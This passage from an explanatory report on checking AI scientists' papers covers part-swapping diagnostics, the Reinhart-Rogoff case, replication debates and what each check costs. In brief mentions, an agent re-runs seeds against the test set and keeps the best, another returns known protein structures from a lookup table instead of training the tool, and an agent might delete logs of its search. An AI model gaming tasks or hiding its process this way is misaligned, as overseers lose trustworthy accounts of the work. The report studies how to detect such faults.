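| Model | 72.2 | 73.3 |
| Training | 71.9 | 73.5 |
| Evaluation | 72.1 | 73.4 |

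Only data preparation changes accuracy by more than the noise, and exchanging it closes nearly the whole gap in both directions. The checker then divides that stage into smaller steps and repeats the exchange. The supplied code cleans the text, drops every text longer than 400 words, and splits the rest into training and test data. Dropping long texts from only the training data leaves the new program's accuracy at about 72, while dropping them from only the test data raises it to 73.4.

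The test data contain 2,000 texts, of which 100 are longer than 400 words. The model labels only about 47% of those 100 correctly, compared with 73.4% of the others, so leaving them out raises the score without improving the model. The baseline does just as badly on the long texts, which is why the gain hardly changed. This last test needs no retraining, because the checker can score the same saved predictions with and without the long texts. Since both scores come from the same predictions, the choice of seeds can't explain the difference.

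Counting the records would have revealed the filter sooner, since one program scores 1,900 texts and the other 2,000. Such quick comparisons are worth making first. But two programs written separately differ in dozens of places, most of them harmless, and finding a difference doesn't show that it caused the gap. Kohler and colleagues' disputed causes came from such comparisons, whereas an exchange measures how much each difference changes the result.

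Some differences are easy to overlook because few people think of them as choices. Gundersen and colleagues list 41 design decisions that can change a study's conclusion, including a network's initial weights, the order in which it sees the training data, and how the researcher searched for good settings. A checker who has swapped the obvious parts without finding the cause can check the list for other candidates.

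Each extra exchange also adds a chance of mistaking noise for a cause. With eight independent comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is about 34%. The checker should repeat an exchange with new seeds before concluding that the exchanged part caused the difference.

### When two choices act together

Exchanging one part at a time works well if each choice has its own separate effect. Suppose instead that the supplied code rescales its inputs and also trains in large steps, and that large steps work only with rescaled inputs:

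| | Original inputs | Rescaled inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Small steps | 72.1 (the new program) | 72.1 |
| Large steps | 65.0 | 73.4 (the supplied code) |

If the checker adds each choice on its own to the new program, rescaling the inputs changes nothing and taking larger steps makes the result worse, so neither looks like the cause of a higher score. But if the checker starts from the supplied code, undoing either choice removes the advantage, which shows that both matter.

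If the supplied code instead contains two separate filters that each drop the long texts, removing either one leaves the score at 73.4, so both look harmless even though adding either to the new program raises its score. The checker should therefore exchange parts in both directions. More complicated interactions may require testing every combination of choices. The number of combinations doubles with each added choice, so four choices need 16 and nine need 512, each run with several seeds.

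A famous dispute in economics involved such an interaction. *Growth in a Time of Debt* (2010), by Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff, reported that advanced economies with public debt above 90% of GDP shrank by an average of 0.1% a year between 1946 and 2009, while those with debt between 60% and 90% grew by 2.8%. Politicians in several countries cited the paper to support cutting public spending.

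Thomas Herndon, a graduate student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, repeatedly tried and failed to reproduce the result. According to the World Economic Forum's *A brief guide to the Reinhart-Rogoff discussion* (2013), Robert Pollin, one of the professors he worked with, at first assumed that Herndon must be wrong. Reinhart and Rogoff had published their data, but not which series, years and methods they had used. In April 2013 they sent Herndon their working spreadsheet. Herndon, Ash and Pollin used it to reproduce the published numbers closely and find out where they came from, as they describe in *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?* (2013).

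The spreadsheet left out the early post-war years for Australia, Canada and New Zealand, which the paper didn't mention. A formula covered rows 30 to 44 when it should have covered rows 30 to 49, and so omitted five countries. The spreadsheet also averaged each country's growth first and then gave every country equal weight, whether it had spent one year or 19 above the debt threshold. Herndon and colleagues calculated average growth above that threshold for every combination:

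| Choices applied | Average growth |
|---|---|
| None (all data, every year weighted equally) | 2.2% |
| Formula error | 1.9% |
| Excluded years | 1.9% |
| Equal weight for each country | 1.9% |
| Formula error and excluded years | 1.7% |
| Formula error and equal country weights | 1.4% |
| Excluded years and equal country weights | 0.3% |
| All three | 0.0% |
| All three, plus a copying error in one figure | −0.1% |

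Each choice alone lowers the average by 0.3 points. All three together lower it to 0.0%, rather than the 1.3% they would give if their effects added up. Most of the extra drop comes from New Zealand. It had five years above the threshold, with average growth of 2.6%, and the exclusions left only 1951, when its economy shrank by 7.6%. Because countries are weighted equally, that one year counts as much as Britain's 19 years.

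How much each choice seems to matter again depends on the starting point. The three look equally minor when we start from the full data. When we start from the version with all three, correcting only the formula raises growth from 0.0% to 0.3%, restoring only the excluded years raises it to 1.4%, and changing only the weights raises it to 1.7%. The World Economic Forum's guide attributes the −0.1% to "a basic Excel error", but the formula error was the least important of the three.

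Reinhart and Rogoff admitted the formula error but defended the weighting. Herndon and colleagues concede that 19 years from one country may not deserve 19 times the weight of a single year, because growth in one year is related to growth in the next. In the table, this argument appears to matter much less once the missing years are restored. Average growth in high-debt countries is then 1.9% if countries are weighted equally and 2.2% if years are. Either way, high-debt countries grew about one percentage point more slowly than those in the next group down, a much smaller difference than the paper reported.

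### Undocumented choices that carry a result

An undocumented choice can also produce most of an advantage that a paper credits to its main idea. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) examined two reinforcement learning methods, TRPO (2015) and its successor PPO (2017). PPO usually scored higher, and many researchers credited "clipping", a rule meant to stop the program from changing its behaviour too much in one update.

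The standard PPO code contained nine other techniques that its paper left out or barely described. Among them were rescaling the rewards, normalising the program's observations, and gradually reducing the size of the training steps. The TRPO code used for comparison had none of them. Engstrom and colleagues therefore ran each method with and without such extras, training at least 80 programs for each result. The tasks were to control simulated robots, and higher rewards are better:

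| Method | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with extras (the standard code) | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without extras | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with extras | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO without extras | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |

On the Walker2d task, PPO with the extras beats TRPO without them by 501 points. PPO leads by 242 points when both have the extras and trails by 56 when neither does. Anyone who implemented PPO from its paper without the extras would have found no advantage over TRPO on this task, and might have blamed their own code.

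The choice of method still matters. PPO without the extras scores 88 points higher than plain TRPO on Humanoid. The comparison also somewhat favours TRPO with extras, because Engstrom and colleagues searched for its best combination of extras but kept the standard set for PPO. That may explain part of TRPO's large lead on Humanoid. When they removed clipping from PPO and searched for the best extras in the same way, the scores were close to standard PPO's on Hopper and Humanoid but 425 points lower on Walker2d.

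Engstrom and colleagues also tested all 16 combinations of four of the extras, using five seeds and a range of step sizes for each, but lacked the computing power to do this for all nine. Three of the four were necessary for the highest rewards. If an AI scientist's code gives its new method any help that the baseline doesn't get, the checker should test the claim in the same way, by adding the help to the baseline and also removing it from the new method.

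### Why finding a matching variant proves little

Without the supplied code, a checker can only guess which choices the author made, and may be tempted to assume that a variant that gives the reported number is the one the author used.

Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge*, had agents reproduce a 2022 study which reported that old stars near the centre of the Milky Way were spread over about 2.70 kiloparsecs (roughly 8,800 light-years). The agents found the same general pattern but not the same number. The description they worked from didn't specify which of three sets of stars to include, whether to leave out the region close to the plane of the galaxy, or whether to correct a small systematic error in the measurements used to calculate distances.

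Wang and colleagues fixed the list of 12 variants (3 × 2 × 2) in advance, ran them all, and only then compared the results with the published value. The results ranged from 2.16 to 3.53 kiloparsecs, and one variant gave about 2.70.

That match is weak evidence that the original astronomers made those choices. By my calculation, if 12 results were scattered at random between 2.16 and 3.53, at least one would fall within 0.05 of 2.70 about 60% of the time. With a few more open choices, there would be hundreds of variants and a match would be nearly certain, even if the published number came from a bug. Wang and colleagues also conclude that matching the outcome doesn't validate the reasoning behind it.

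A matching variant is more credible if something other than the matching number supports it. Here the variant included a correction for the measurement error, and the original paper gives the size of that error, though not where it describes the calculation. The agents had read the value but didn't realise that the calculation needed it. A second published number can also help. The original sample had about 18,000 to 20,000 stars, but following the stated selection rule gave nearly 30,000. Wang and colleagues couldn't work out why from the paper and the public data, so the explanation remains in doubt.

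The 12 variants are better evidence of how much the distance depends on choices the description leaves open. To show this, the checker has to report all 12, because reporting only the matching one would suggest more precision than the description supports.

Wang and colleagues also examined 13 astronomy papers from *Nature* and found that 11 did not specify at least one choice needed to reach the numerical result. This count is less certain than the 12 variants, because some of the problems they list may come from faulty text extraction. Their own paper also leaves the names of the models and the number of runs to be filled in later.

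### How to report the finding

The cause determines what the author has to correct, so the report should state which of these four findings applies:

| Finding | When it applies | What the author should do |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | The reported value comes from an error, such as the formula that skipped five countries | Correct the value and anything that depends on it |
| Wrong description | The code does something other than what the paper describes | Rewrite the description, or run the described method |
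| Incomplete description | The paper leaves out a choice that changes the result | Add the choice and the reason for it |
| Dependence on one choice | Another reasonable choice gives a materially different result | Report both results, and limit the claim if it holds for only one |

More than one finding may apply. In the invented example, the paper doesn't mention the length filter, so its description is incomplete. If it had stated that the score covered all 2,000 test texts, the description would be wrong. The accuracy also depends on the filter, but the gain over the baseline hardly does. The report should state this because the gain is the paper's main claim.

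When a description is incomplete, it helps to note where a reader could have found the missing detail. *What Papers Don't Tell You* (2026) groups missing decisions by whether a reader can recover them from the code of related papers, by observing the program as it runs, or from common practice in the field. Leaving out a step that nearly everyone in the field takes is a smaller fault than leaving out one that nobody would guess, like the length filter.

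If the gap comes from a bug in the new program, it doesn't count against the paper, and the checker fixes the bug and compares the results again. If no exchange explains the gap, the checker should report it as unexplained and list the exchanges tried, so that the next checker doesn't repeat them.

A good report of a finding also gives the size of the effect. For the text classifier, it could be this short: "The paper reports 73.4% accuracy. The supplied code leaves out the 100 test texts longer than 400 words, and the paper does not mention this omission. Accuracy on all 2,000 texts is 72.1%, and the gain over the baseline is 2.1 points instead of the reported 2.2."

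## Testing the same claim with a different experiment

Suppose the AI scientist corrects its paper on the text classifier. It now scores all 2,000 test texts and reports an accuracy of 72.1% for the new method and 70.0% for the baseline. The rerun and the reimplementation both reproduce these numbers, and the code matches the paper's description. But the paper also includes the sentence "We trained the method with 40 different settings and report the one with the highest test accuracy."

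The design is flawed because the author chose the settings with the same texts that measure the method's accuracy. Suppose all 40 settings had the baseline's true accuracy of 70%. On 2,000 texts, each score would have a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3/2,000), or about 1.0 percentage points. The best of 40 independent scores would be on average 2.16 standard errors too high, or about 72.2%. In practice the inflation would be smaller, because different settings of one method make many of the same mistakes. Selection could therefore explain all or only part of the 2.1-point gain.

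Neither a rerun nor a reimplementation can show how much this flaw inflates the gain. A rerun tries the same 40 settings on the same texts, and so does a faithful reimplementation, because the paper describes that procedure. Even if a different setting scores best in the new program, its score will be about as inflated. A careful reader will notice the flaw, since the paper discloses it, but it takes a different experiment to find out how much of the gain would remain without it.

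Real projects have this problem too. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues let agents submit unlimited attempts for scoring as they searched for better ways to train a model. They acknowledge that this made their test set "essentially" a validation set. In an extreme case, an agent tried many seeds, kept the best-scoring model, used it to train the next one, and repeated the cycle.

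### The procedure

1. State the claim without its method. "With setting 17, our method scores 72.1% on these texts" is a statement about one experiment. The claim behind it is that the method labels texts more accurately than standard training does, by about two percentage points. Keep the size in the claim, because almost any result is compatible with a method that merely "helps".

2. Write down where the claim should hold. The title and abstract usually imply a scope, and the paper's explanation of the method may narrow it. If the paper attributes the gain to better handling of rare words, the gain should be largest in texts with many of them. Where the paper gives no limits, ask the author to state some before anyone has seen the new result.

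3. Choose what to change, starting with the part under suspicion:

| Change | Fault it can reveal | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh examples from the same source | Settings chosen on the test data | Patterns found throughout that source |
| A dataset from another source | A shortcut that works only on the first dataset | Dependence on one model |
| Another model | A trick that relies on one model's abilities | Faults in the data or the measure |
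| Another measure | A higher score without the improvement it stands for | Faults in the data |

The smallest change, collecting new texts from the same source, is enough for the classifier. The winning setting stays the same, and both methods are scored on the new texts. Other faults need a bigger change. Wen and colleagues had a second set of test problems, chosen to differ from the training problems, but some tricks that exploited patterns in the maths and coding data worked there too. It is better to change one thing at a time where possible, because if the data, model and measure all change and the gain disappears, nobody will know which change was responsible.

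4. Check that the new test can detect an improvement at all. Include a method that other people have already shown to work, and make sure that the baseline leaves room for a better score. Crandall and Sherman (2016), in *On the scientific superiority of conceptual replications for scientific progress*, recommend similar precautions in psychology, namely pilot tests and checks that the experiment changed what it was meant to change.

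5. Decide in advance which results would count for the claim and which against it. For the classifier, the checker might decide that a gain below one point doesn't matter. The result then supports the claim if the whole 95% confidence interval for the gain lies above one point, counts against it if the whole interval lies below, and is undecided otherwise.

6. Make the test large enough. If g is the claimed gain, m the smallest gain that matters, and d the share of texts that only one of the two methods labels correctly, an 80% chance of confirming a true claim takes about 7.85 × d/(g − m)² texts. With d = 15%, g = 2.1 points and m = 1 point, that is about 9,700 texts. About 2,700 would be enough to tell a gain of 2.1 from zero. These figures cover only the variation between texts, so the checker also needs several seeds for each method.

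7. Report every attempt. A checker who tries five datasets and mentions the two that worked has repeated the original paper's mistake.

With 9,700 texts, the interval extends about 0.8 points on either side of the measured gain. A gain of 2.1 points would support the claim, a gain of 0.1 would count against it, and a gain of 1.2 would leave it undecided.

### What a failure means

A failed conceptual replication may mean that the claim is false, that it holds more narrowly than the paper states, or that the new test was poor. Crandall and Sherman trace this problem back to a 1906 argument by the physicist Pierre Duhem that an experiment always tests an idea together with the methods used to examine it. A failed test therefore doesn't show whether the idea or the methods are at fault.

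A failure should therefore lower confidence more when the test is better. For example, suppose a claim has an even chance of being true, and 95% of false claims would fail the test. If only 10% of true claims would also fail, a failure lowers the chance that the claim is true to about 10%. If the set-up is so poor that 60% of true claims would fail, a failure lowers it only to 39%.

Computational work has an advantage here, because the checker can return to the original experiment and move away from it in small steps. A psychologist can't bring back the participants of 1956. For the classifier, the steps might end in one of these ways:

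| Result | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|
| The gain disappears on fresh texts from the same source | The reported gain came from choosing settings on the test data, and the claim is false |
| The gain remains on fresh texts but disappears on a second dataset, where an established method still helps | The claim is true of a narrower range of texts than the paper states |
| On the second dataset, the established method doesn't help either | The test can't detect improvements there, so the verdict is "blocked" |

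The second explanation is easy to abuse, since an author can always suggest some hidden condition that the new experiment failed to meet. Crandall and Sherman argue that anyone who proposes such a condition has to test it. If the AI scientist replies that its method needs long texts, the checker can predict a gain on the long texts in a third dataset but not on the short ones, and then test that prediction.

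If the gain also appears on another dataset, the claim becomes more credible, but the original 72.1% may still be inflated. The paper should then report the gain from the new experiment, because nobody selected that result.

### The dispute in psychology

Psychologists have long argued about how much to change when they repeat a study. In their terms, a direct replication follows the original procedure as closely as possible with new participants, so it counts in this report as a mild conceptual replication. A conceptual replication in their sense also changes how the researchers measure or manipulate the things they study.

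*Shall we really do it again?* (Schmidt, 2009) classifies replications by their purpose. A researcher may want to rule out chance, an artefact of the experiment or fraud, to find out whether a result extends to other people, or to test the hypothesis behind it. Testing the hypothesis requires a different procedure from the original experiment's. Under Schmidt's classification, which kind of replication is better depends on what the researcher doubts.

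Harold Pashler and Christine Harris argued in 2012 that conceptual replications can mislead a field when journals prefer positive results. Researchers publish a successful one as support for the original claim, but abandon a failed one because they conclude that they changed too much. Readers see only the successes, so a false claim can accumulate apparent support.

Crandall and Sherman reply that people explain away failed direct replications too. They concede that the temptation is stronger with conceptual replications, which differ from the original in more ways, but they propose designing these tests more carefully and publishing the failures. Their main argument against relying on direct replication is that it repeats any flaw in the original procedure. In 1956 Jack Brehm reported that after choosing between two items, people like the chosen one more and the rejected one less. Many laboratories,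 including one that tested monkeys, repeated his procedure and got the same result. In 2010 Keith Chen and Jane Risen showed that the procedure, and therefore every direct replication of it, could produce this pattern even if nobody's preferences had changed, because a choice also reveals which item the person already preferred.

This argument applies unchanged to a rerun or a reimplementation of the classifier paper, but some of Crandall and Sherman's other arguments don't. They also argue that exact replication is practically impossible in social psychology because culture and the meaning of questions keep changing. A stored dataset doesn't change, so a checker can repeat most computations exactly, unless they depend on a remote model that its provider has altered. Crandall and Sherman expect the scientific community to correct errors over many years, studies and laboratories. Someone who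 has to decide this week whether to trust an AI scientist's paper can't count on that, because it's possible that nobody else will ever test the claim.

Pashler and Harris's objection is stronger for AI scientists than for people. An agent can quickly try a worthless method on ten datasets and have a 40% chance of at least one apparent success at the usual 5% significance threshold. The objection is also easier to answer for AI scientists, because software can log every run automatically, whereas nobody records the experiments that psychologists abandon.

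### How often claims survive new data

The largest recent evidence comes from SCORE, a DARPA-funded programme on the credibility of social and behavioural research. According to the Population Association of America's notice *Collection of Papers Reporting SCORE Outcomes* (2026), the programme involved 865 researchers and sampled 3,900 papers published between 2009 and 2018. It defined replicability as getting the same result from new data with the same analysis, so its replication rates provide little evidence about experiments that change the design more radically.

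Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, attempted to replicate 274 positive claims from 164 of these papers. They found a statistically significant result in the original direction for 151 claims, or 55.1% (95% interval 49.2% to 60.9%). The rate by paper was 49.3%. They found only modest variation between disciplines, from 42.5% to 63.1%.

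Small samples don't easily explain the failures. The median replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect of the original size, though less if the true effect was smaller. Tyner and colleagues expected some decline because they chose only positive results, which are more likely than others to have benefited from luck, as with the best of the 40 settings. The success rate also depended heavily on how they judged success, ranging from 28.6% to 74.8% across 13 methods. A checker who picks the method after seeing the data could therefore report almost any verdict.

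*ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Obadage and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can do this work on 39 SCORE claims. Human teams had already tested each claim on new data against preregistered criteria, and 20 of the claims met them. An agent had to extract the details of the original study, search the web for suitable new data, plan and run the analysis, and decide whether the claim had passed. Nguyen and colleagues supplied the new data after the search stage so that a failed search would not ruin the later stages.

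| Model | Agreement with the human verdict |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76.9% |
| o3 | 66.7% |
| GPT-4o | 61.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 48.7% |

An agent that always answered "passed" would have agreed on 51.3% of the claims. With only 39 claims, the 95% interval for GPT-5's agreement rate runs from about 62% to 87%. Newer models may well do better. Another language model scored GPT-5 and o3 at about 95% for running the analyses, so most of their wrong verdicts probably came from subtler faults, such as departing from the plan or misreading the output. When Nguyen and colleagues withheld the human-written code, GPT-5 produced better plans but agreed less often with the human verdict.

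The agents did worst at finding data. In the 19 studies for which suitable data were on the web, no model found all of the human team's sources in more than three studies, and the best model found at least one source in 12. These numbers may understate the agents' ability, since a different dataset might also have been suitable, but a person should still approve the data before an agent begins a conceptual replication. An agent's verdict could also be wrong even if it agrees with the human team's, since the human test may have been poor.

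### Trying agents' methods elsewhere

Wen and colleagues gave nine agents, each running Claude Opus 4.6, the problem of training a strong model with labels from a weaker one. They measured success by the "performance gap recovered", where 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher and 1 means it does as well as it would after training on correct labels. On a dataset of chat preferences, two people reached a best score of 0.23 in seven days, while the agents reached 0.97 in five.

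Wen and colleagues then tried two of the agents' methods on maths and coding problems, allowing new settings but no changes to the methods. The scores are in Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). The best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on maths and 0.47 on coding, which was still twice the human baseline. The second recovered 0.75 on maths but made the results worse on coding. It relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much less accurate for code. The claim for the second method is therefore narrower than its maths score suggests, and someone following step 2 of the procedure might have predicted the failure.

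A larger-scale test was less successful. Wen and colleagues applied one method to Claude Sonnet 4, using different preference data and Anthropic's own training system, and gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They blame the way they asked the model to choose between two answers, which gave only a weak signal. If they are right, the test was a poor one. But the model, data and software all changed at once, so the result is equally compatible with the method working only in its original setting. Anthropic's summary describes the tested method as the agents' most effective, but the technical account identifies it as one that scored 0.78 on the original task, so the one that scored 0.97 may never have been tested on Sonnet 4.

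A later study built more of these tests into its design. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each behaviour, the agents tried to improve scores on three to five benchmarks. The winning methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score. The researchers caution that a winner picked from roughly 150 noisy scores looks better than it is, a problem the classifier paper also had.

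The tests on new ground are more persuasive:

- On a benchmark that the agents had never seen, the top method beat the untrained model for all ten behaviours.
- The gains persisted in models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. For four of the ten behaviours, the larger model also came from a different developer.
- In Petri, a system in which one model probes another through simulated conversations, the methods did better than the untrained model for almost every behaviour and length of conversation.

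Chen, Wen and Kirchner used the unseen benchmark to decide which of the leading methods to take into the Petri and larger-model tests. The benchmark therefore served as validation data, and they reserved Petri, which had not influenced any selection, as the final test. The classifier paper needed the same separation between validation and test data. However, the comparison with an untrained model is a fairly weak test, because a method can pass it without being better than existing training methods.

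The improvement did not generalise when the agents optimised only one benchmark. Two further searches required more novel methods. Their results matched or beat the usual ones on the benchmarks, but under Petri the new method was much better for power seeking and worse for sycophancy. In other work, Anthropic similarly found that training a model on dilemmas resembling an evaluation improved its score on that evaluation but not its behaviour in separate audits.

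In another experiment, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. This training closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. This shows that the search can work on a large model, but it doesn't test whether the small-model methods transfer, because the agent developed new training data for the larger one. The agent also optimised its score on Petri directly, so Petri was no longer an independent test for this model.

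## Choosing a check: what each exposes and what it costs

Testing every claim with a new experiment would be the most thorough check of a hundred papers by AI scientists, but hardly anyone could pay for it, and cheaper checks find many of the faults. The table compares four checks on eight faults. "Exposed" means the check normally reveals the fault if the checker follows the full procedure. "Missed" means the check normally gives the same result with or without the fault.

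| Fault | Rerun | Reading the code | Reimplementation | Conceptual replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A number the code never produced | Exposed: the code prints another number, or none | Sometimes: a missing script is visible, but a wrong output often isn't | Sometimes: the new result differs only if the invented one was far off | Sometimes: only if the claim is false as well |
| The best of many seeds reported | Sometimes: the original seed repeats the score, but new seeds lower it | Sometimes: the search may be in the code or logs, unless the agent deleted it | Exposed: with enough seeds, the luck doesn't carry over | Sometimes: the gain shrinks, but the new design may be the reason |
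| A different method in the code | Missed: the code does what it did before | Exposed: the text and the code conflict | Sometimes: two methods can give similar scores | Sometimes: only if the tester builds the described method anew |
| Hidden preprocessing that changes the result | Sometimes: a scripted filter runs again, but a file edited by hand has no script behind it | Exposed: the number of records drops at a step the paper omits | Exposed: the new code keeps the records | Missed: new data give a different number anyway |
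| An undocumented setting that carries the result | Missed: the setting is in the code | Sometimes: the setting is visible, but its importance isn't | Exposed: the result doesn't appear unless the reimplementer guesses the setting | Sometimes: reused code brings the setting along |
| A bug in a shared library | Missed: the same library has the same bug | Missed: the bug is outside the repository | Sometimes: only if the new code uses another library | Sometimes: only if the new experiment uses another library |
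| A design flaw stated openly | Missed: the rerun repeats the flaw | Sometimes: paper and code agree, so the reader has to recognise the flaw | Missed: the new code follows the flawed description | Exposed: if the new design avoids the flaw |
| A result confined to one dataset | Missed: the data are the same | Missed: nothing in the code is wrong | Missed: the data are the same | Exposed: if the new data come from elsewhere |

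Only the rerun reliably exposes a reported number that the code never produced, and it doesn't reliably expose any other problem on the list. No check reliably exposes a bug in a shared library, but the checker can partly make up for this by repeating the central calculation on a small input with a second library, which takes minutes and needs no model training.

Every cell in the table applies only if the checker can finish the check. In *ReproBridge* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2026), five people tried to reproduce 1,463 results from 36 papers accepted at ICML 2026, using the authors' code and, if they wished, coding agents. Their measurements were compatible with the published value for 70.3% of the results and incompatible for 12.5%. Missing files, broken dependencies or faulty code blocked 12.7%, and 4.4% needed more computing power or access than they had. About one result in six therefore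 got no verdict, even though the sample excluded papers whose code or other materials were unavailable.

### What people and agents have charged

Language model prices change within months, so each figure here has a date. Running most agents incurs API charges, the fees for using a model over the internet, which depend on how many tokens (short pieces of text) the model reads and writes.

Rerunning supplied code is cheap when the computation is small. In *PaperRepro*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o agents to assess social-science papers with their code and data, and reported an average API charge of $1.67 per paper in March 2026. About $1.04 of this went to executing the code, $0.33 to preparing the environment and $0.31 to scoring.

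Using a weaker model for the execution step cut the cost to $0.81 per paper, but the share of packages that ran fell from 72% to 48%. Over 100 papers, that saves $86 and leaves 24 more packages that don't run. If a person then spends an hour on each of them, the saving is about $3.60 per hour of extra work.

Reruns by people take far more time. The *American Journal of Political Science* has a university archive verify the results of accepted articles before publication. *Should Journals Be Responsible for Reproducibility?* (Jacoby, Lafferty-Hess and Christian, 2017) puts the work at about eight hours per manuscript, including preparing the files for public release.

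Checking only the last step can take much less time. In a 2026 study, Hicsonmez and colleagues timed five experienced reviewers who recomputed a metric from saved result files. A short script that used public libraries took about five minutes, and a longer one with a custom metric took 45 minutes to an hour. This check catches a missing square root or a copying error, but the result files could still be false.

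Reimplementation costs vary widely with the task. In the April 2025 PaperBench release, Starace and colleagues estimated that a 12-hour attempt to reimplement one paper, by an agent using OpenAI's o1, cost about $400 in API charges. Grading the attempt with a language model added about $66, while a human expert would have needed tens of hours to grade it. The people in their comparison worked for 48 hours on an attempt.

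*ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower costs for agents that built biological AI tools from a paper or just its abstract. In October 2026 the average attempt cost $12.73 for a molecular design tool, $19.22 for one that designs protein sequences, and $31.24 for one that generates protein structures. These figures include API charges and a graphics processor. The tasks were different and the agents were free to choose another method, so the figures don't show that reimplementation became 20 times cheaper in 18 months. One agent returned known protein structures from a lookup table instead of training the most complex tool.

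In 2026, Kohler and colleagues recorded each agent's tokens, running time and charges when it reimplemented social-science papers. The most accurate agent, GPT-5.4 in OpenCode, used the most tokens, took the longest and cost the most. For a given paper, writing twice as many tokens was associated with a grade 0.17 points higher on a scale from 0 to 5. Much of that link came from differences between agents. After allowing for them, it fell to 0.10 points and could be due to chance. Kohler and colleagues didn't deliberately vary token use, so a checker can't assume that letting a given agent use more tokens will improve its work.

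In Falck and colleagues' 2026 study, human judgement probably cost more than computing. An agent had at most an hour on one-seventh of an H200, a high-end GPU, which would cost about 70 cents plus API charges, assuming $5 an hour for the whole chip. Experts received £150 to rank three or six attempts, or £25 to £50 per attempt before bonuses.

Of the work on the list, reading logs took the most time. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents six days and thousands of dollars of API credits and computing to investigate the main questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the original authors rejected both resulting papers. The team then spent over a hundred hours analysing the logs, according to its summary, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*.

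That is more than 50 hours per paper, though finding out why research went wrong takes longer than confirming a number. The logs showed that the agents had quickly abandoned their most promising ideas based on low-quality or synthetic data. A checker who looked only at the code behind the final results could easily miss this.

| Work | Date | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Agents assess a social-science paper with its code (*PaperRepro*) | March 2026 | $1.67 in API charges |
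| Staff verify an article and prepare its files (*American Journal of Political Science*) | 2017 | About 8 hours |
| A reviewer recomputes a metric (Hicsonmez and colleagues) | 2026 | 5 minutes to an hour |
| An agent builds a small biological tool (Muthupandiyan and colleagues) | October 2026 | $12.73 to $31.24, including computing |
| An agent attempts a machine-learning paper (PaperBench) | April 2025 | About $400 in API charges, plus $66 for grading |
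| A person attempts a machine-learning paper (PaperBench) | April 2025 | 48 hours |
| An expert ranks three or six attempts at a figure (Falck and colleagues) | 2026 | £150, plus bonuses |
| Researchers analyse the logs behind two papers (*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*) | July 2026 | Over 100 hours |

### Cheaper code, but the same training

Cheaper coding agents don't reduce the cost of running the experiment. In ReproBAIT, the average attempt cost about $21, with $10.32 going to API charges and $10.74 to the GPU. If API charges fell by 90%, the attempt would still cost $11.77. The tools were small, and Muthupandiyan and colleagues caution that larger ones would need much more computing.

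Suppose a method trains for a week on eight GPUs at $3 per GPU-hour. One run then costs about $4,000. Comparing the method with a baseline over five seeds takes ten runs, or about $40,000, and getting the code for free would save perhaps $10 of that. A full rerun has to repeat the training, as a reimplementation does, but reading the code or evaluating a saved model doesn't. Wang and colleagues could test 398 of their 1,029 reproducible results (39%) by evaluation alone.

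Roger Pielke, a political scientist, argued in November 2026 that the time and resources needed to independently check published research have "collapsed". His own example supports this claim. In 1999 he and Chris Landsea reported that hurricanes did more damage in the United States in La Niña years than in El Niño years, and he got the same result when he repeated the analysis with the coding agent Claude Code.

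That study has one value of each variable for each of 73 years, so the analysis takes almost no computing. The new analysis also used a newer temperature record, different thresholds and another way of adjusting damage for economic growth, so it was partly a conceptual replication. It had 23 La Niña years where the original had 22, and 20 El Niño years where the original had 22. Pielke could tell that these changes were harmless because he had co-written the original paper, but a checker who didn't know the subject would have needed longer.

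His other example shows that checking an audit's findings can still take a lot of expert time. An anonymous auditor used AI tools to examine 138 papers by the economists Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman and listed 147 serious problems, classing 53 as defects and 94 as contested choices. If an expert needs two hours to judge each one, the full list would take 294 hours. The auditor also withheld the code and data, which makes the list harder to verify.

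Pielke's claim seems right for a first check of an analysis that needs little computation. It doesn't extend to repeating expensive training, and it is doubtful for deciding which alleged errors are real. Pielke himself expects AI tools to produce false claims of error along with genuine ones, and thinks expert judgement can't be replaced for now.

### A budget for 100 papers

A check is worth its cost if the faults it finds would have done more harm than that. It should get credit only for faults that earlier checks missed. For N papers, the net value of a check is

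V = N × (Σ p × m × d × h − k)

The sum runs over the kinds of fault. For each kind, p is the share of papers with the fault, m is the share of those faults that earlier checks missed, d is the chance that this check finds a missed fault, and h is the harm avoided by finding it. The cost of the check per paper is k.

The next table groups the faults into four kinds to keep the arithmetic short. An "m" marks a measured input, and all other numbers are assumptions.

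| Fault | Papers affected, of 100 | Found by reading | Found by rerun | Found by reimplementation | Found by conceptual replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number the code never produced | 10 | 30% | 80% | 50% | 10% |
| Different method in the code | 29 (m) | 80% (m) | 0% | 50% | 20% |
| Undocumented choice that carries the result | 15 | 40% | 0% | 70% | 20% |
| Flawed design or narrow result | 20 | 20% | 0% | 0% | 70% |

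The 29 comes from Shen and colleagues' study of one system's repositories, and the 80% from Liu and colleagues' tests on known discrepancies, so both may be wrong for another system. People in ReproBridge reached a verdict on 83% of results, slightly above the 80% for the rerun.

Costs per paper assume that a person's time is worth $100 an hour:

| Check | API charges | Computing | A person's time | Total |
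|---|---|---|---|---|
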